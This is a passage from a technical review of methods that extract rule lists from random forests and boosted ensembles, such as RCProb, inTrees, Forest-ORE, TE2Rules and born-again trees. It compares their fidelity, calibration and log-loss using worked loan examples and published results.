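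This is an extreme case, and Obregon acknowledges that naive Bayes can be overconfident when conditions overlap. Raising *n*<sub>0</sub> gives naive Bayes less weight, but in a smaller test with forests, raising it from 50 to 400 made the probabilities slightly worse. Obregon did not report results for values below 50.

### Three scores against real outcomes

Obregon judges the probabilities by log-loss, Brier score and calibration error. With *q<sub>i</sub>*(*y*) for the probability that the rules give to class *y* for case *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* for the real outcome, the first two are

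$$\text{log-loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i(y_i), \qquad \text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y}\bigl(q_i(y)-\mathbf 1[y_i=y]\bigr)^2$$

Lower is better for both. They differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Probability stated for the predicted class | Log-loss if right | Log-loss if wrong | Brier if right | Brier if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
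| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.005 | 1.81 |
| 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 2 |

To keep log-loss finite, Obregon replaces a probability of zero with a tiny positive number, which the paper gives as 10<sup>−15</sup>. A wrong prediction made with complete certainty therefore has a log-loss of 34.5.

To calculate the calibration error, the program sorts cases into ten bins by the probability of the predicted class. For each bin, it finds the gap between the average probability and the share of correct predictions. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in the bin. If a bin has 20 predictions with an average probability of 0.95 and 16 of them are correct, the gap is 0.15.

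Cautious, uninformative probabilities can easily have a low calibration error. DefragTrees, another extraction method in the comparison, typically reduces an ensemble to about three rules. Its predicted probabilities average 0.72, and its predictions are right 72% of the time. It has the lowest calibration error of all the methods, but also the lowest fidelity.

The ensemble appears in none of these formulas. Rules can improve on all three scores while moving further from the ensemble's own probabilities.

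### Results on 23 data sets

Obregon ran five-fold cross-validation three times on each of 23 data sets and gave every method the same source ensembles. For each case, the first matching rule supplied both the class and the probability. These are the averages:

| Source and method | Log-loss | Brier score | Calibration error | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random forest** | 0.30 | 0.168 | 0.068 | |
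| RuleCOSI+ | 1.90 | 0.228 | 0.090 | 90.9% |
| RCProb | 0.44 | 0.210 | 0.062 | 91.6% |
| inTrees | 0.72 | 0.252 | 0.068 | 88.2% |
| DefragTrees | 0.66 | 0.351 | 0.040 | 76.2% |
| **Gradient boosting** | 0.42 | 0.178 | 0.064 | |
| RuleCOSI+ | 1.69 | 0.223 | 0.081 | 92.0% |
| RCProb | 0.49 | 0.210 | 0.057 | 91.0% |
| inTrees | 0.78 | 0.260 | 0.073 | 86.5% |
| DefragTrees | 0.64 | 0.362 | 0.042 | 72.9% |

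RCProb used fewer rules than RuleCOSI+ and had a lower log-loss on 21 of the 23 data sets, for both forests and boosted ensembles. For forests, the average log-loss was 0.44 with RCProb and 1.90 with RuleCOSI+, compared with 0.30 for the forests themselves. Fidelity did not differ significantly between the two methods in the main tests, which correct for twelve comparisons, but Obregon cautions that this does not establish that the methods are equivalent. For boosting, RCProb's fidelity was one percentage point lower, a difference that was significant only in a secondary analysis with a weaker correction.

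RCProb's lower log-loss comes largely from avoiding probabilities of exactly 1.0. Excluding default rules, 72.6% of the rules that RuleCOSI+ extracted from forests gave a probability of 1.0, as did 71.5% of those it extracted from boosted ensembles. None of RCProb's rules did. A wrong prediction made with a probability of 1.0 has a log-loss of 34.5, so such mistakes on only 5.5% of test cases would be enough to produce an average log-loss of 1.90.

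The size of the improvement in log-loss depends heavily on the small number that replaces a probability of zero. In one test on the wart data, RuleCOSI+ made wrong predictions with complete certainty for three of 18 patients and had a log-loss of 4.65. That figure fits a replacement value of 10<sup>−12</sup>, not 10<sup>−15</sup>. A value of 0.001 would have reduced it to about 1.2. The Brier score limits how much any one mistake can add to the score, and it shows no significant difference between RCProb and RuleCOSI+ for either kind of ensemble. RCProb clearly removes false certainty, but the change in log-loss exaggerates its overall advantage.

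The gain also varied across rules. For forests, Obregon grouped the rules by how many test cases each one decided. When a rule decided fewer than ten cases, its stated probability was too high by an average of 19 points with RuleCOSI+ and 13 with RCProb. For rules that decided 30 to 99 cases, RCProb did worse, at 4.3 points compared with 2.6 for RuleCOSI+. Smoothing helps most for rules with little data, where it removes only about a third of the error.

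An earlier version of the paper presented RCProb mainly as a way to save time and reported that it was about 22 times as fast as RuleCOSI+. In the revised version, the two take about the same time on forests, 13.3 and 13.0 seconds on average, and the main argument for RCProb is now its probabilities.

### Repairs after extraction

Temperature scaling can also correct the probabilities of a finished rule list. It divides all log-odds by one number, chosen on held-out cases with known outcomes. This leaves every predicted class, and therefore fidelity, unchanged. On six data sets, scaling cut the log-loss from 1.14 to 0.29 for rules that RuleCOSI+ extracted from forests, while RCProb reached 0.25 without scaling.

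Most of the problem is easy to repair if the user can spare the held-out cases. But temperature scaling gives the same new probability to every rule with an original probability of 1.0, whether it matched five training cases or 500, whereas RCProb distinguishes between such rules.

Combining several rules also softens the probabilities. In Obregon's tests, a case that matched any RuleCOSI+ rule from a forest matched 4.3 of them on average. Where the rules were identical, using all matching rules instead of only the first lowered log-loss from 1.70 to 1.42. For RCProb, log-loss fell only from 0.456 to 0.447. Across the full tests, fidelity differed by less than half a percentage point between the two methods. Using all matching rules makes the explanation less direct, because no single rule accounts for the prediction.

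### Measuring the distance directly

Scores against real outcomes don't measure how closely the rules match the ensemble. If RCProb's rules and the forest had the average Brier scores in the table, 0.210 and 0.168, on a two-class data set, the root mean squared error (RMSE) between their probabilities could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.43. It would be near 0.03 if the rules and the forest erred by similar amounts on the same cases, and near 0.43 if they erred on different cases.

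A validator who wants to know whether the rules reproduce the ensemble's probabilities should measure that distance itself. Obregon's twelve main measures do not include it. For a list in which rule *r* decides *n<sub>r</sub>* test cases, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i\in r}(p_i-q_r)^2=\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i\in r}(p_i-\bar p_r)^2+(\bar p_r-q_r)^2$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the ensemble's probability for case *i*, *p̄<sub>r</sub>* is the average of these probabilities over the cases the rule decides, and *q<sub>r</sub>* is the probability given in the rule. The first part is the spread of the ensemble's probabilities within each rule, which a single number cannot reproduce, so reducing it takes more or different rules. The second part is the error in *q<sub>r</sub>*, which the validator can remove by replacing *q<sub>r</sub>* with the ensemble's average,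 ideally calculated on a separate set of cases.

Suppose a rule determines the prediction for 100 applicants. The ensemble gives half of them a default probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, and 95 of the 100 later default. The rule assigns all of them a probability of 0.95, the share that defaulted.

| Probability stated by the rule | Fidelity | RMSE from the ensemble | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
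| 0.95, the real frequency | 100% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.70, the ensemble's average | 100% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Changing the rule's predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.70 brings it much closer to the ensemble's but doubles the rule's log-loss. A lender that plans to replace the ensemble with the rules should keep 0.95. A validator should prefer 0.70, because it shows that the ensemble understates these applicants' risk by 25 percentage points.

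## Losses from relabelled rules, conflicting rules and the default rule

In the last example, the rule predicted default whether its probability came from real outcomes or from the ensemble, so fidelity was the same. Fidelity changes when one probability is above one half and the other is below it, because the rule's class then depends on which one the program uses.

### Real outcomes or the ensemble's predictions

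Suppose 100 applicants match a rule's conditions. The ensemble predicts default for 40 of them, but 55 later default. The rule has to give all 100 the same class.

| Source of the rule's class | Class | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common real outcome | default | 40% | 55% |
| Ensemble's most common prediction | repay | 60% | 45% |

If these applicants make up a tenth of all cases, using real outcomes lowers overall fidelity by two percentage points and raises overall accuracy by one.

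The ensemble's own errors limit how much is at stake. Let *e* be the share of matching cases for which the ensemble predicts default, and *d* the share that really default, with *e* below one half and *d* above it. Using real outcomes costs 1 − 2*e* in fidelity and gains 2*d* − 1 in accuracy, and the two add up to

$$(1-2e)+(2d-1)=2(d-e)$$

The ensemble must be wrong on at least *d* − *e* of the matching cases, which is 15% here. The combined shift in fidelity and accuracy is therefore at most twice the ensemble's error rate on those cases. The choice of label matters most where the ensemble is often wrong. If the ensemble is right on 98% of the matching cases, that choice can shift the two measures by at most four points in total.

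inTrees uses real outcomes. Boström, Gurung and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Random Forest Predictions with Association Rules*, conclude that it therefore aims for accuracy rather than fidelity. If the matching cases split evenly, the code that Deng and colleagues print in the manual takes the class whose label comes first, which in R normally means alphabetical order. A region with 50 defaults and 50 repayments would become "default" only because D comes before R.

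### Training on the ensemble's predictions

Oracle coaching avoids the mismatch by making the ensemble's predictions the training target. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) does this for a model that classifies the nodes of a graph, so that any remaining disagreement is a fault of the rules. With inTrees, a disagreement can come from the rule's conditions or its label, and the fidelity figure doesn't show which.

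Boström and colleagues compared both kinds of label on eight data sets, with forests of 100 trees. Two of their methods label each tree's paths with that tree's prediction. The other two collect the conditions that a training case meets across the trees and label them with the forest's prediction. All four then search for combinations of conditions that reliably occur with one class.

| Class attached to the conditions | Test cases with a rule that contradicts the forest | Test cases with no matching rule |
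|---|---|---|
| Tree's prediction, counted once per leaf | 11% | 27% |
| Tree's prediction, counted once per training case | 18% | 22% |
| Forest's prediction, conditions from all trees | 7% | 34% |
| Forest's prediction, conditions from agreeing trees only | 5% | 34% |

Rules with the forest's labels contradicted the forest less often, but they also matched fewer cases. Among cases with at least one matching rule, contradiction rates were roughly 15%, 23%, 11% and 8%, so lower coverage doesn't fully explain the advantage. The methods also differ in how they assemble conditions, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

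The results of a larger and more recent comparison seem to conflict with this. On 39 classification data sets, Mairhöfer and colleagues found that inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest. Two oracle-coached trees came second and third, although they, unlike inTrees, were trained to reproduce the forest's predictions.

One reason is that the two targets, the forest's predictions and the real outcomes, are mostly the same. If a forest is right on 90% of its training cases, only one label in ten changes when its predictions replace the outcomes. Another is that the oracle-coached trees could only describe large groups. Mairhöfer and colleagues required every leaf to hold at least a tenth of the training cases, which limited each tree to ten leaves, whereas inTrees accepts rules that match only 1% of cases.

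Results from Obregon support the second explanation. A supplementary ranking of five methods includes the ordinary decision tree, which learns from real outcomes. The tree's average rank for agreement with forests was 2.4, close to RuleCOSI+ at 2.3 and well ahead of inTrees at 3.4. It had an average of 28 leaves, compared with 15 rules for inTrees. In both studies, how finely the rules could divide the cases seems to have mattered more than where their labels came from.

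### When several rules match

Rules from different trees overlap, so they can give the same applicant different classes. Suppose an applicant matches these three:

| Rule | Matching past loans | Defaults | Default probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The loan has a guarantor | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | repay |
| 2. Two or more missed payments | 200 | 112 | 0.56 | default |
| 3. Debts above half of income | 160 | 96 | 0.60 | default |

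The prediction depends on how the program combines them:

| Method | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First match | rule 1 decides | repay |
| Majority vote | two votes to one | default |
| Sum of probabilities, equal weights | 1.26 / 3 = 0.42 | repay |
| Sum weighted by matching loans | 213 / 410 = 0.52 | default |

If the ensemble flags this applicant, two of the methods reproduce its prediction and two do not, even though all four use identical rules. A fidelity figure therefore applies only to a set of rules combined in a particular way. inTrees normally uses the first matching rule, but its package also contains a function that lets all matching rules vote. Testing the list with one method does not measure its fidelity when it is applied with the other.

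A vote among two or four rules can also end in a tie, in which case the inTrees voting function again picks the class that comes first alphabetically.

Weighted sums take several forms. According to *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), the rule learner CN2-unordered takes a weighted average of the matching rules' probabilities. Node harvest does the same with weights it fits to the data. In SIRUS, every rule contributes to every prediction, because each rule has one value for cases that meet its conditions and another for those that don't. The first rule above might add one amount for applicants with a guarantor and a different amount for everyone else. SIRUS therefore needs no default rule, but the reader has to add up the values from all the rules to work out any applicant's prediction.

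In Obregon's tests, summing instead of taking the first match changed fidelity by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy hardly changed either. Where the rules from RuleCOSI+ were identical under both methods, their average F1 score on forests was 0.840 with the first match and 0.841 with the sum. Overlapping rules probably usually predict the same class. The cases where they conflict may still matter to a validator, who can list them by finding applicants who match rules that predict different classes.

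### Changing the order of a list

Suppose the three rules above form a list, and 20 of 1,000 new applicants have both a guarantor and two or more missed payments. Rule 1 comes first, so the list predicts repayment for all 20. Moving rule 2 to the top changes those 20 predictions to default and leaves the other 980 unchanged. If the ensemble predicts default for 5 of the 20, the list now agrees with it on 5 of them instead of 15, and fidelity falls by one percentage point.

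Swapping two neighbouring rules changes an applicant's prediction only if the rules predict different classes and the applicant matches both of them but no earlier rule. A validator can count these applicants before making the swap.

A rule's label can also become wrong when another rule is placed ahead of it. Rule 2 predicts default because 112 of its 200 matching loans defaulted. In the small loan tree, most of those defaults were among the 120 borrowers who also owed more than 40% of their income. If a rule for that group comes first, rule 2 decides only the remaining 80 loans, of which 28 defaulted, so its label is wrong for 65% of them. inTrees guards against this by recomputing every rule's error on the remaining cases as it builds the list, but that does not cover changes someone later makes to the list by hand.

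*Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* argues that ranking rules to settle conflicts imposes an order on a set that was supposed to have none. A higher-ranked rule can then override a lower one wherever they overlap, which makes the lower rule a poor description of the cases that meet its conditions.

In Obregon's tests on forests, cases that matched at least one inTrees rule matched 3.7 on average. About 37% of the rules matched some test cases but were never the first rule to match a case, so deleting them would not have changed any prediction on the test set. A reader could easily think these rules affect the list's predictions.

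### Cases that match no rule

If a share *c* of cases matches at least one ordinary rule, overall fidelity is

$$F = c\,F_{\text{rules}} + (1-c)\,F_{\text{default}}$$

where the two fidelities on the right apply to the covered cases and to those left to the default rule. With 90% coverage, 96% fidelity on covered cases and 60% on the rest, the overall figure is 92.4%. The default rule decides a tenth of the cases and causes more than half of the disagreements.

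Rare classes tend to end up under the default rule. Suppose the lender sorts 1,000 past loans into three risk grades, with 900 in grade A, 80 in B and 20 in C. One rule matches eight loans, all in grade C. Its coverage is 0.8%, below the 1% minimum, so inTrees discards it. If no other rule predicts grade C, broader rules or the default rule will classify those loans, and both are likely to predict a more common grade. Class fidelity for grade C could then be zero, while overall fidelity would drop by only about two percentage points if the ensemble assigns 2% of loans to that grade.

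*Forest-ORE* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) measures a rule's coverage relative to the size of the class it predicts. The same rule has a class coverage of 8/20, or 40%, well above the paper's minimum of 2.5%.

A default rule can also be the only rule that predicts a common class. Haddouchi and Berrado made an artificial data set of 840 cases in which two variables jointly determine which of two classes a case belongs to, with about half of the cases in each class. The inTrees list had two rules for the first class and predicted the second only through the default rule. It classified every test case correctly, but it didn't describe any of the patterns that lead to the second class.

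The forest classified only about 90% of these cases correctly because of a third, irrelevant variable. A validator who read the list would see rules that describe the data perfectly, but would not see the forest's errors.

### How Forest-ORE selects rules

Forest-ORE extracts every path from a random forest as a rule, filters the rules and then chooses among them by solving an optimisation problem. Each rule keeps the class that its leaf predicts, but Forest-ORE discards the rule if fewer than 51% of the training cases it matches belong to that class. A rule that covers a group in which the forest is usually wrong will normally fail this test. The effect is similar to that of inTrees, which relabels rules instead.

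The program minimises the total cost of the selected rules:

$$\min \sum_j s_j\left[\,1+(1-\text{conf}_j)+(1-\text{cov}_j)+0.1\,a_j+0.05\,l_j\,\right]$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the program selects rule *j* and 0 otherwise. The confidence conf<sub>*j*</sub> is the share of matching training cases for which the rule's prediction is correct, and cov<sub>*j*</sub> is its coverage. The last two terms are small penalties for the number of variables and of variable values in the rule, both scaled to at most 1. A rule that matches 20% of cases and is right on 95% of them costs 1 + 0.05 + 0.80 = 1.85, plus up to 0.15 for its length. Since every rule costs at least 1, the program prefers a few broad rules. The selection must also meet four constraints:

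- No training case matches more than three selected rules.
- At most half of the covered cases match two or more.
- The error rate on covered cases is at most one percentage point above the forest's.
- The rules cover at least 97.5% of the training cases that the candidate rules covered.

The selected rules predict by majority vote. The forest supplies the candidate rules and an error rate to match, but none of the program's terms or constraints compares the rules' predictions with the forest's, so the rules may make different errors.

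The constraints also allow rare classes to go uncovered. In the example with three risk grades, grade C makes up 2% of loans. The program could leave all of them uncovered and still meet the coverage constraint, and the error constraint ignores uncovered cases. Adding a rule for eight of these loans would worsen the objective by almost 2, so the objective favours leaving it out.

### Where Forest-ORE and inTrees disagree with the forest

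Haddouchi and Berrado tested Forest-ORE on 36 data sets, with forests of 100 trees and ten random splits into training and test cases. They also built inTrees lists from the same forests. The table gives average fidelity on the test cases.

| Method and cases | Share of cases | Fidelity | Fidelity where the forest was right | Fidelity where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forest-ORE, all cases** | 100% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 74.1% |
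| Covered by a rule | 95.2% | 95.5% | 97.0% | 80.3% |
| Left to the default rule | 4.8% | 54.5% | 55.9% | 49.6% |
| **inTrees list, all cases** | 100% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| Covered by a rule | 82.3% | 92.5% | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Left to the default rule | 17.7% | 76.7% | 78.9% | 65.0% |

Forest-ORE's default rule applies to about one case in twenty but accounts for roughly a third of all disagreements with the forest. Haddouchi and Berrado let the program leave some cases uncovered so that the rules need not fit outliers and noisy data. The default rule's fidelity on these cases is low because no single class suits such a mixed group. The inTrees default rule agrees with the forest more often because it covers a larger and easier group, which can include much of a common class. Overall, the inTrees list has fewer rules than Forest-ORE's and agrees with the forest less often.

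Before the optimisation, there were more than 100 candidate rules per class on average, and they agreed with the forest on 95.6% of the cases they covered. The three or four rules per class that remained afterwards agreed on 95.5% of the cases they covered. However, coverage fell from 99.0% to 95.2%, which left more cases to the default rule. This accounted for almost all of the drop in overall fidelity from 95.2% to 93.2%.

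Haddouchi and Berrado also ran the list-building step of inTrees on the rules that Forest-ORE had selected. Coverage fell further, to 90.8%, and overall fidelity fell to 91.7%, although fidelity on covered cases rose slightly to 95.9%. The shorter ordered list again reduced overall fidelity because it left more cases to the default rule.

Both methods reproduced only about three-quarters of the forest's errors. Haddouchi and Berrado consider it more interesting to match the forest's correct predictions. That preference suits someone who wants to learn about the data, but not someone validating the forest.

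Fidelity is probably lower on these cases for two reasons. Forests make many of their errors when the trees' votes are close, and a small change to the rules can then reverse the prediction. Real outcomes also influence the selection of rules, so both methods favour rules that correct the forest. Haddouchi and Berrado did not test a version that uses the forest's predictions throughout, so their results can't separate the two causes.

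### Newer evidence on rare classes

Haddouchi and Berrado found 90.8% for inTrees, close to Obregon's 88.2% for forests, but neither Obregon nor Mairhöfer and colleagues separate cases that a rule covers from those left to the default rule.

The good ranking of inTrees in the study by Mairhöfer and colleagues provides little evidence of how well it handles rare classes. Before training any models, they merged outcome classes that each made up less than 20% of a data set into a single class called "other". This removed many of the small classes that a default rule might absorb.

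Their simulations kept such classes. One task was to recognise the ten digits from the segments of a faulty display, using 200 training cases, and inTrees agreed poorly with the forest. In these simulations, the typical inTrees list contained five to nine conditions in total, hardly enough to give each of ten digits its own rule.

Haddouchi and Berrado found a similar pattern in accuracy. They measured macro recall, the share of each class's cases that a model identifies, averaged so that every class counts equally. The inTrees list did significantly worse than all six other models on the 17 data sets with more than two classes, but significantly worse than only two of seven on the two-class data sets.

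### Relabelling a finished list

A validator can measure how much fidelity a rule list loses through its labels by giving each rule, including the default rule, the class that the ensemble predicts most often for the cases the rule decides. With the same conditions in the same order, no other labels could agree with the ensemble on more of these cases. The rise in fidelity is the loss that the old labels caused, and the remaining disagreement comes from the conditions and their order.

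For the 100 applicants at the start of this section, relabelling raises fidelity from 40% to 60%. As with any other setting, the validator should choose the labels before the final test, using applicants who are not in that test. When rules vote, changing one rule's label can also affect predictions for cases that other rules match, so relabelling the rules one by one does not guarantee the best result.

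Relabelling helps little when the ensemble's predictions for a group are mixed. If the ensemble predicts that 45% of the applicants left to the default rule will default on their loans, the best single label matches its predictions for 55% of them. Adding rules for this group could improve agreement. Another option, used by Boström and colleagues, is to make no prediction and count the applicants as unexplained. This lowers coverage but avoids presenting a guess as a description of the ensemble.

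## Rules that combine several trees, and exact equivalence

Adding rules improves fidelity only if the new rules can represent how the ensemble computes its predictions. Some predictions depend on several trees at once, and no rule taken from a single tree can represent those.

Suppose a boosted model has a base score of −1.5 and three trees with one test each. The first tree adds 1 if the applicant missed two or more payments, the second adds 1 if debts exceed 40% of income, and the third adds 1 if the applicant has spent less than a year in their current job. An applicant who meets one of these conditions scores −0.5, which gives a default probability of 38%. One who meets two scores 0.5, which gives 62%. The model therefore predicts default whenever at least two of the conditions hold.

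If each condition holds for 20% of applicants, independently of the others, the model flags 10.4% of all applicants. It flags only 36% of those with two or more missed payments, so the best label for a rule with that condition alone is "repay". The same is true of the other two conditions. Every rule drawn from a single tree therefore predicts repayment, so fidelity is 89.6% but class fidelity for flagged applicants is zero. Three rules that each join conditions from two trees, such as "if the borrower missed two or more payments and owes more than 40% of income, predict default", reproduce the model exactly.

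Deeper trees reduce the problem, because one path can then hold several conditions, but they don't remove it. Lal and colleagues tested SkopeRules, which keeps high-precision rules from single trees, on bank-marketing data with ten three-level trees. It found no rules for the rarer class. Its overall fidelity was 93.6%, but its fidelity for that class was zero.

RuleCOSI+ also combines rules from different trees, but it selects which ones to keep using real outcomes, whereas TE2Rules, by Lal and colleagues, uses the ensemble's predictions.

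### How TE2Rules searches

TE2Rules handles models with two classes and writes rules for only one of them, the positive class (here, default). Cases that match no rule get the other class. Since all the rules predict the same class, they can't conflict, and their order makes no difference. The program works as follows:

1. Run the ensemble on a set of cases. Record each case's predicted class and every node it visits in every tree, from the root to the leaf.
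2. Treat each node as a candidate rule whose conditions are the tests on the path to that node. Discard the candidate if the ensemble flags none of the cases that visit the node. Accept it as a rule if the ensemble flags at least 95% of them. This share is the rule's precision.
3. Join the remaining candidates in pairs, taking the two nodes from different trees. A case matches the pair if it visits both nodes. Discard or accept each pair by the same two tests, then go on to combinations of three trees, four trees and so on.
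4. Stop when the accepted rules match every case that the ensemble flags, or after a chosen number of stages.
5. Pick a small group of accepted rules that together match the same flagged cases as all of them.

In the three-tree example, the first stage accepts nothing, because the ensemble flags at most 36% of the applicants who reach any one node. The second stage finds the three two-condition rules, each with 100% precision. Together they match every flagged applicant, so the search ends.

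A tree with eight leaves has 15 nodes, and a combination can use one of them or leave the tree out, which gives 16 options per tree. Ten such trees allow about a trillion combinations. The program can skip most of them because adding a node to a combination never increases the number of matching cases. If no flagged case passes through both of two nodes, then no larger combination containing both nodes can match a flagged case.

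### Results on court and census data

The COMPAS data describe defendants in the United States, and the models predict who will reoffend within two years. TE2Rules extracted 316 rules from a boosted model with 50 trees, and the last step reduced them to 10. On test cases, their fidelity was 94.9% overall, 99.4% where the ensemble predicted reoffending and 91.5% where it did not.

These figures imply that the ensemble flagged about 43% of the test cases and that in roughly 95% of the disagreements, the rules flagged a case that the ensemble did not. The ensemble flagged only about 90% of the people whom the rules flagged, although each rule had to reach 95% during the search. Some of this loss probably comes from testing on new cases. Errors also add up when rules overlap. If two rules each match 100 people, the ensemble might flag the same 95 in both groups, while the other five differ. Together,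 the two rules would then match 105 people, of whom the ensemble flags 90.5%.

An earlier version of the paper lists 14 rules from another 50-tree model of the same data. One predicts reoffending for everyone aged 19 or under, which Lal and colleagues regard as a hint of possible discrimination. Another predicts it for African American men aged 22 or under with at most one prior offence. A validator can check each rule directly against the ensemble, so rules like these are useful even if the whole set has a fidelity of only 94.3%.

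The earlier version also compares TE2Rules with three rivals on the Adult data, where models predict from census records who earns more than $50,000 a year. With ten trees, fidelity was 90.2% for inTrees, 89.6% for RuleFit, 97.7% for SkopeRules and 100% for TE2Rules. (The introduction calls the source model a random forest, while the results list it as a boosted model.)

This comparison is of limited use because each competing method trained its own ensemble and extracted rules from it, so the four methods summarised different models. The class fidelities also imply that the competing methods' ensembles predicted the higher income for fewer than one person in ten. A rule that always predicted the lower income would therefore have had a fidelity above 90%, at least as high as that of inTrees and RuleFit.

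Joining trees also explains little of TE2Rules' lead in overall fidelity. TE2Rules had already reached 98.7%, ahead of all three competing methods, before it joined any trees. Joining them improved class fidelity more, raising it from 77.7% to 100% for people predicted to have a high income.

### What the second stage adds

For larger ensembles, most of the benefit comes from pairs of trees. The table shows two of the 50-tree models at the 95% precision limit.

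| Source ensemble | Trees joined | Rules | Fidelity | Class fidelity, flagged | Class fidelity, not flagged | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, three levels | none | 4 | 90.1% | 40.4% | 99.7% | 13 seconds |
| | up to two | 33 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.7% | 2 minutes |
| | up to three | 37 | 97.6% | 100% | 97.1% | 6.8 hours |
| COMPAS, five levels | none | 21 | 95.2% | 94.6% | 95.7% | 1 second |
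| | up to two | 28 | 93.9% | 99.7% | 89.7% | 90 seconds |
| | up to three | 29 | 93.2% | 100% | 88.3% | 4 hours |

On the Adult data, single-tree rules missed most of the people the ensemble flagged, and rules combining two trees recovered nearly all of them. Two nodes from three-level trees can supply up to six conditions, often enough to isolate a group that the ensemble almost always flags. The third stage had few flagged people left to find, and it took hours because there are far more triples than pairs.

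On the COMPAS data, overall fidelity fell with each stage. Single-tree rules already covered 94.6% of the flagged cases, so later rules could add few more, and each could also cover some cases that the ensemble does not flag. The program decides when to stop based only on coverage of the flagged cases, so it kept searching while fidelity declined. A validator should compare the stages on separate cases and keep the best one, which may be the first.

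Requiring 100% precision stops the rules from flagging any case used in the search that the ensemble does not flag, but the search takes longer and needs more rules. For a COMPAS model with 20 trees, TE2Rules reached 98.0% fidelity with seven rules in 0.4 seconds when the required precision was 95%. At 100% precision, it reached 100% fidelity with 19 rules in 49.5 seconds. Joining trees also mattered more at 100% precision, where fidelity on flagged cases was 68.9% with single-tree rules and 97.3% with pairs.

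### From a sample to every possible input

Lal and colleagues call rules with 100% fidelity an exact decomposition of the ensemble, but the search can guarantee agreement only on the cases it used. Even if the rules and the ensemble also agree on 1,000 new cases, the 95% upper limit on their disagreement rate is about 0.3%. That limit does not apply to combinations of values that rarely or never occur among such cases.

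Equality on every possible input requires a proof. For tree ensembles a proof is possible, because their predictions change only at thresholds. If the trees test debts at 30%, 40% and 60% of income, these thresholds divide all possible debt levels into four intervals, and moving within an interval changes nothing. Doing the same for every variable cuts the whole input space into boxes, or cells, and the ensemble gives a single answer throughout each cell. With *h<sub>j</sub>* different thresholds on variable *j* and *p* variables,

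$$\text{number of cells}=\prod_{j=1}^{p}(h_j+1)$$

The three-tree loan model has one threshold on each of three variables and therefore eight cells. Checking one applicant from each cell would prove that the three joined rules are equivalent to the model. A model with ten variables and nine thresholds on each has ten billion cells, so checking them one by one is impractical.

Counting combinations of leaves gives a different upper limit. Each input reaches one leaf per tree, so ten trees with eight leaves each allow 8<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Most of these are empty because their conditions contradict each other. For example, no applicant can reach both a leaf that requires debts above 40% in one tree and a leaf that requires debts of at most 30% in another. But finding the possible combinations is a large part of the work.

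### Born-again trees

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, merge the cells into a single decision tree that gives the ensemble's answer for every input. Their algorithm finds the smallest such tree, measured either by its depth or by its number of leaves. It uses dynamic programming, which means that it solves each smaller problem once and stores the answer. For a region *R*, made up of neighbouring cells that form a larger box, the smallest possible depth is

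$$\Phi(R)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if all cells in } R \text{ have the same class}\\[4pt] \min\limits_{\text{splits}}\bigl[\,1+\max\{\Phi(R_1),\Phi(R_2)\}\,\bigr] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the two parts of the region after a threshold splits it. To minimise the number of leaves, the algorithm adds the leaf counts of the two parts instead of taking the greater of their depths.

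In the three-tree loan model, the region "two or more missed payments, debts above 40%" has two cells, both with the class "default", so its depth is 0. The region "two or more missed payments, debts of 40% or less" has one cell of each class, so it needs one more test, on time in the job. The region for two or more missed payments therefore has a depth of 2, and the whole space has a depth of 3. The resulting tree has six leaves. Splitting on payments first or on debts first can produce the same region, so storing the answer for each region saves time. A region also never needs a deeper tree than a region that contains it, so the algorithm can rule out many splits without trying them.

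Vidal and colleagues applied this to forests of ten trees, each with at most three levels, after reducing each continuous variable to ten values. The table gives averages over ten forests per data set for the version that minimises the number of leaves.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest exact tree | Time to find it | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 23 minutes | 23 |
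| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 0.1 seconds | 11 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 39 | 0.2 seconds | 12 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 12 | 0.01 seconds | 6 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 18 seconds | 31 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 6 seconds | 14 |

The exact tree had fewer leaves than the ten trees it replaced on three data sets, but almost 15 times as many on the breast cancer data. Its size is also hard to predict. On the FICO data, it ranged from 4 to 107 leaves, depending on which part of the data the forest was trained on.

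Running time grew exponentially with the number of variables and much more slowly with the number of trees. It fell when the forest was trained on more cases, because the trees became more alike and used fewer different thresholds. A faster version chooses splits by evaluating them on 1,000 random cells and uses a solver to prove that a region has only one class before making it a leaf. Its trees are still exact, with about 20% more leaves on average, and it took 1.1 seconds on the breast cancer data set instead of 23 minutes. It also finished within a minute on a data set with 50 variables and over 130,000 cases.

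No known algorithm is fast for every ensemble, because the problem is NP-hard. The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a forest. Each of the puzzle's *k* requirements becomes a tree that votes "true" if the input meets it, and another *k* − 1 trees always vote "false". "True" can win only if all *k* requirements hold, so telling whether the forest ever predicts "true" would solve the puzzle. The same argument shows that even checking whether a given tree is equal to the ensemble is NP-hard.

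The exact tree reproduces the forest's majority vote. Vidal and colleagues grew the forests with scikit-learn, which averages the trees' predictions instead, and the two methods can give different results in close cases. The approach would also work for averages, since they too are constant within each cell.

### Leaves that no training case reaches

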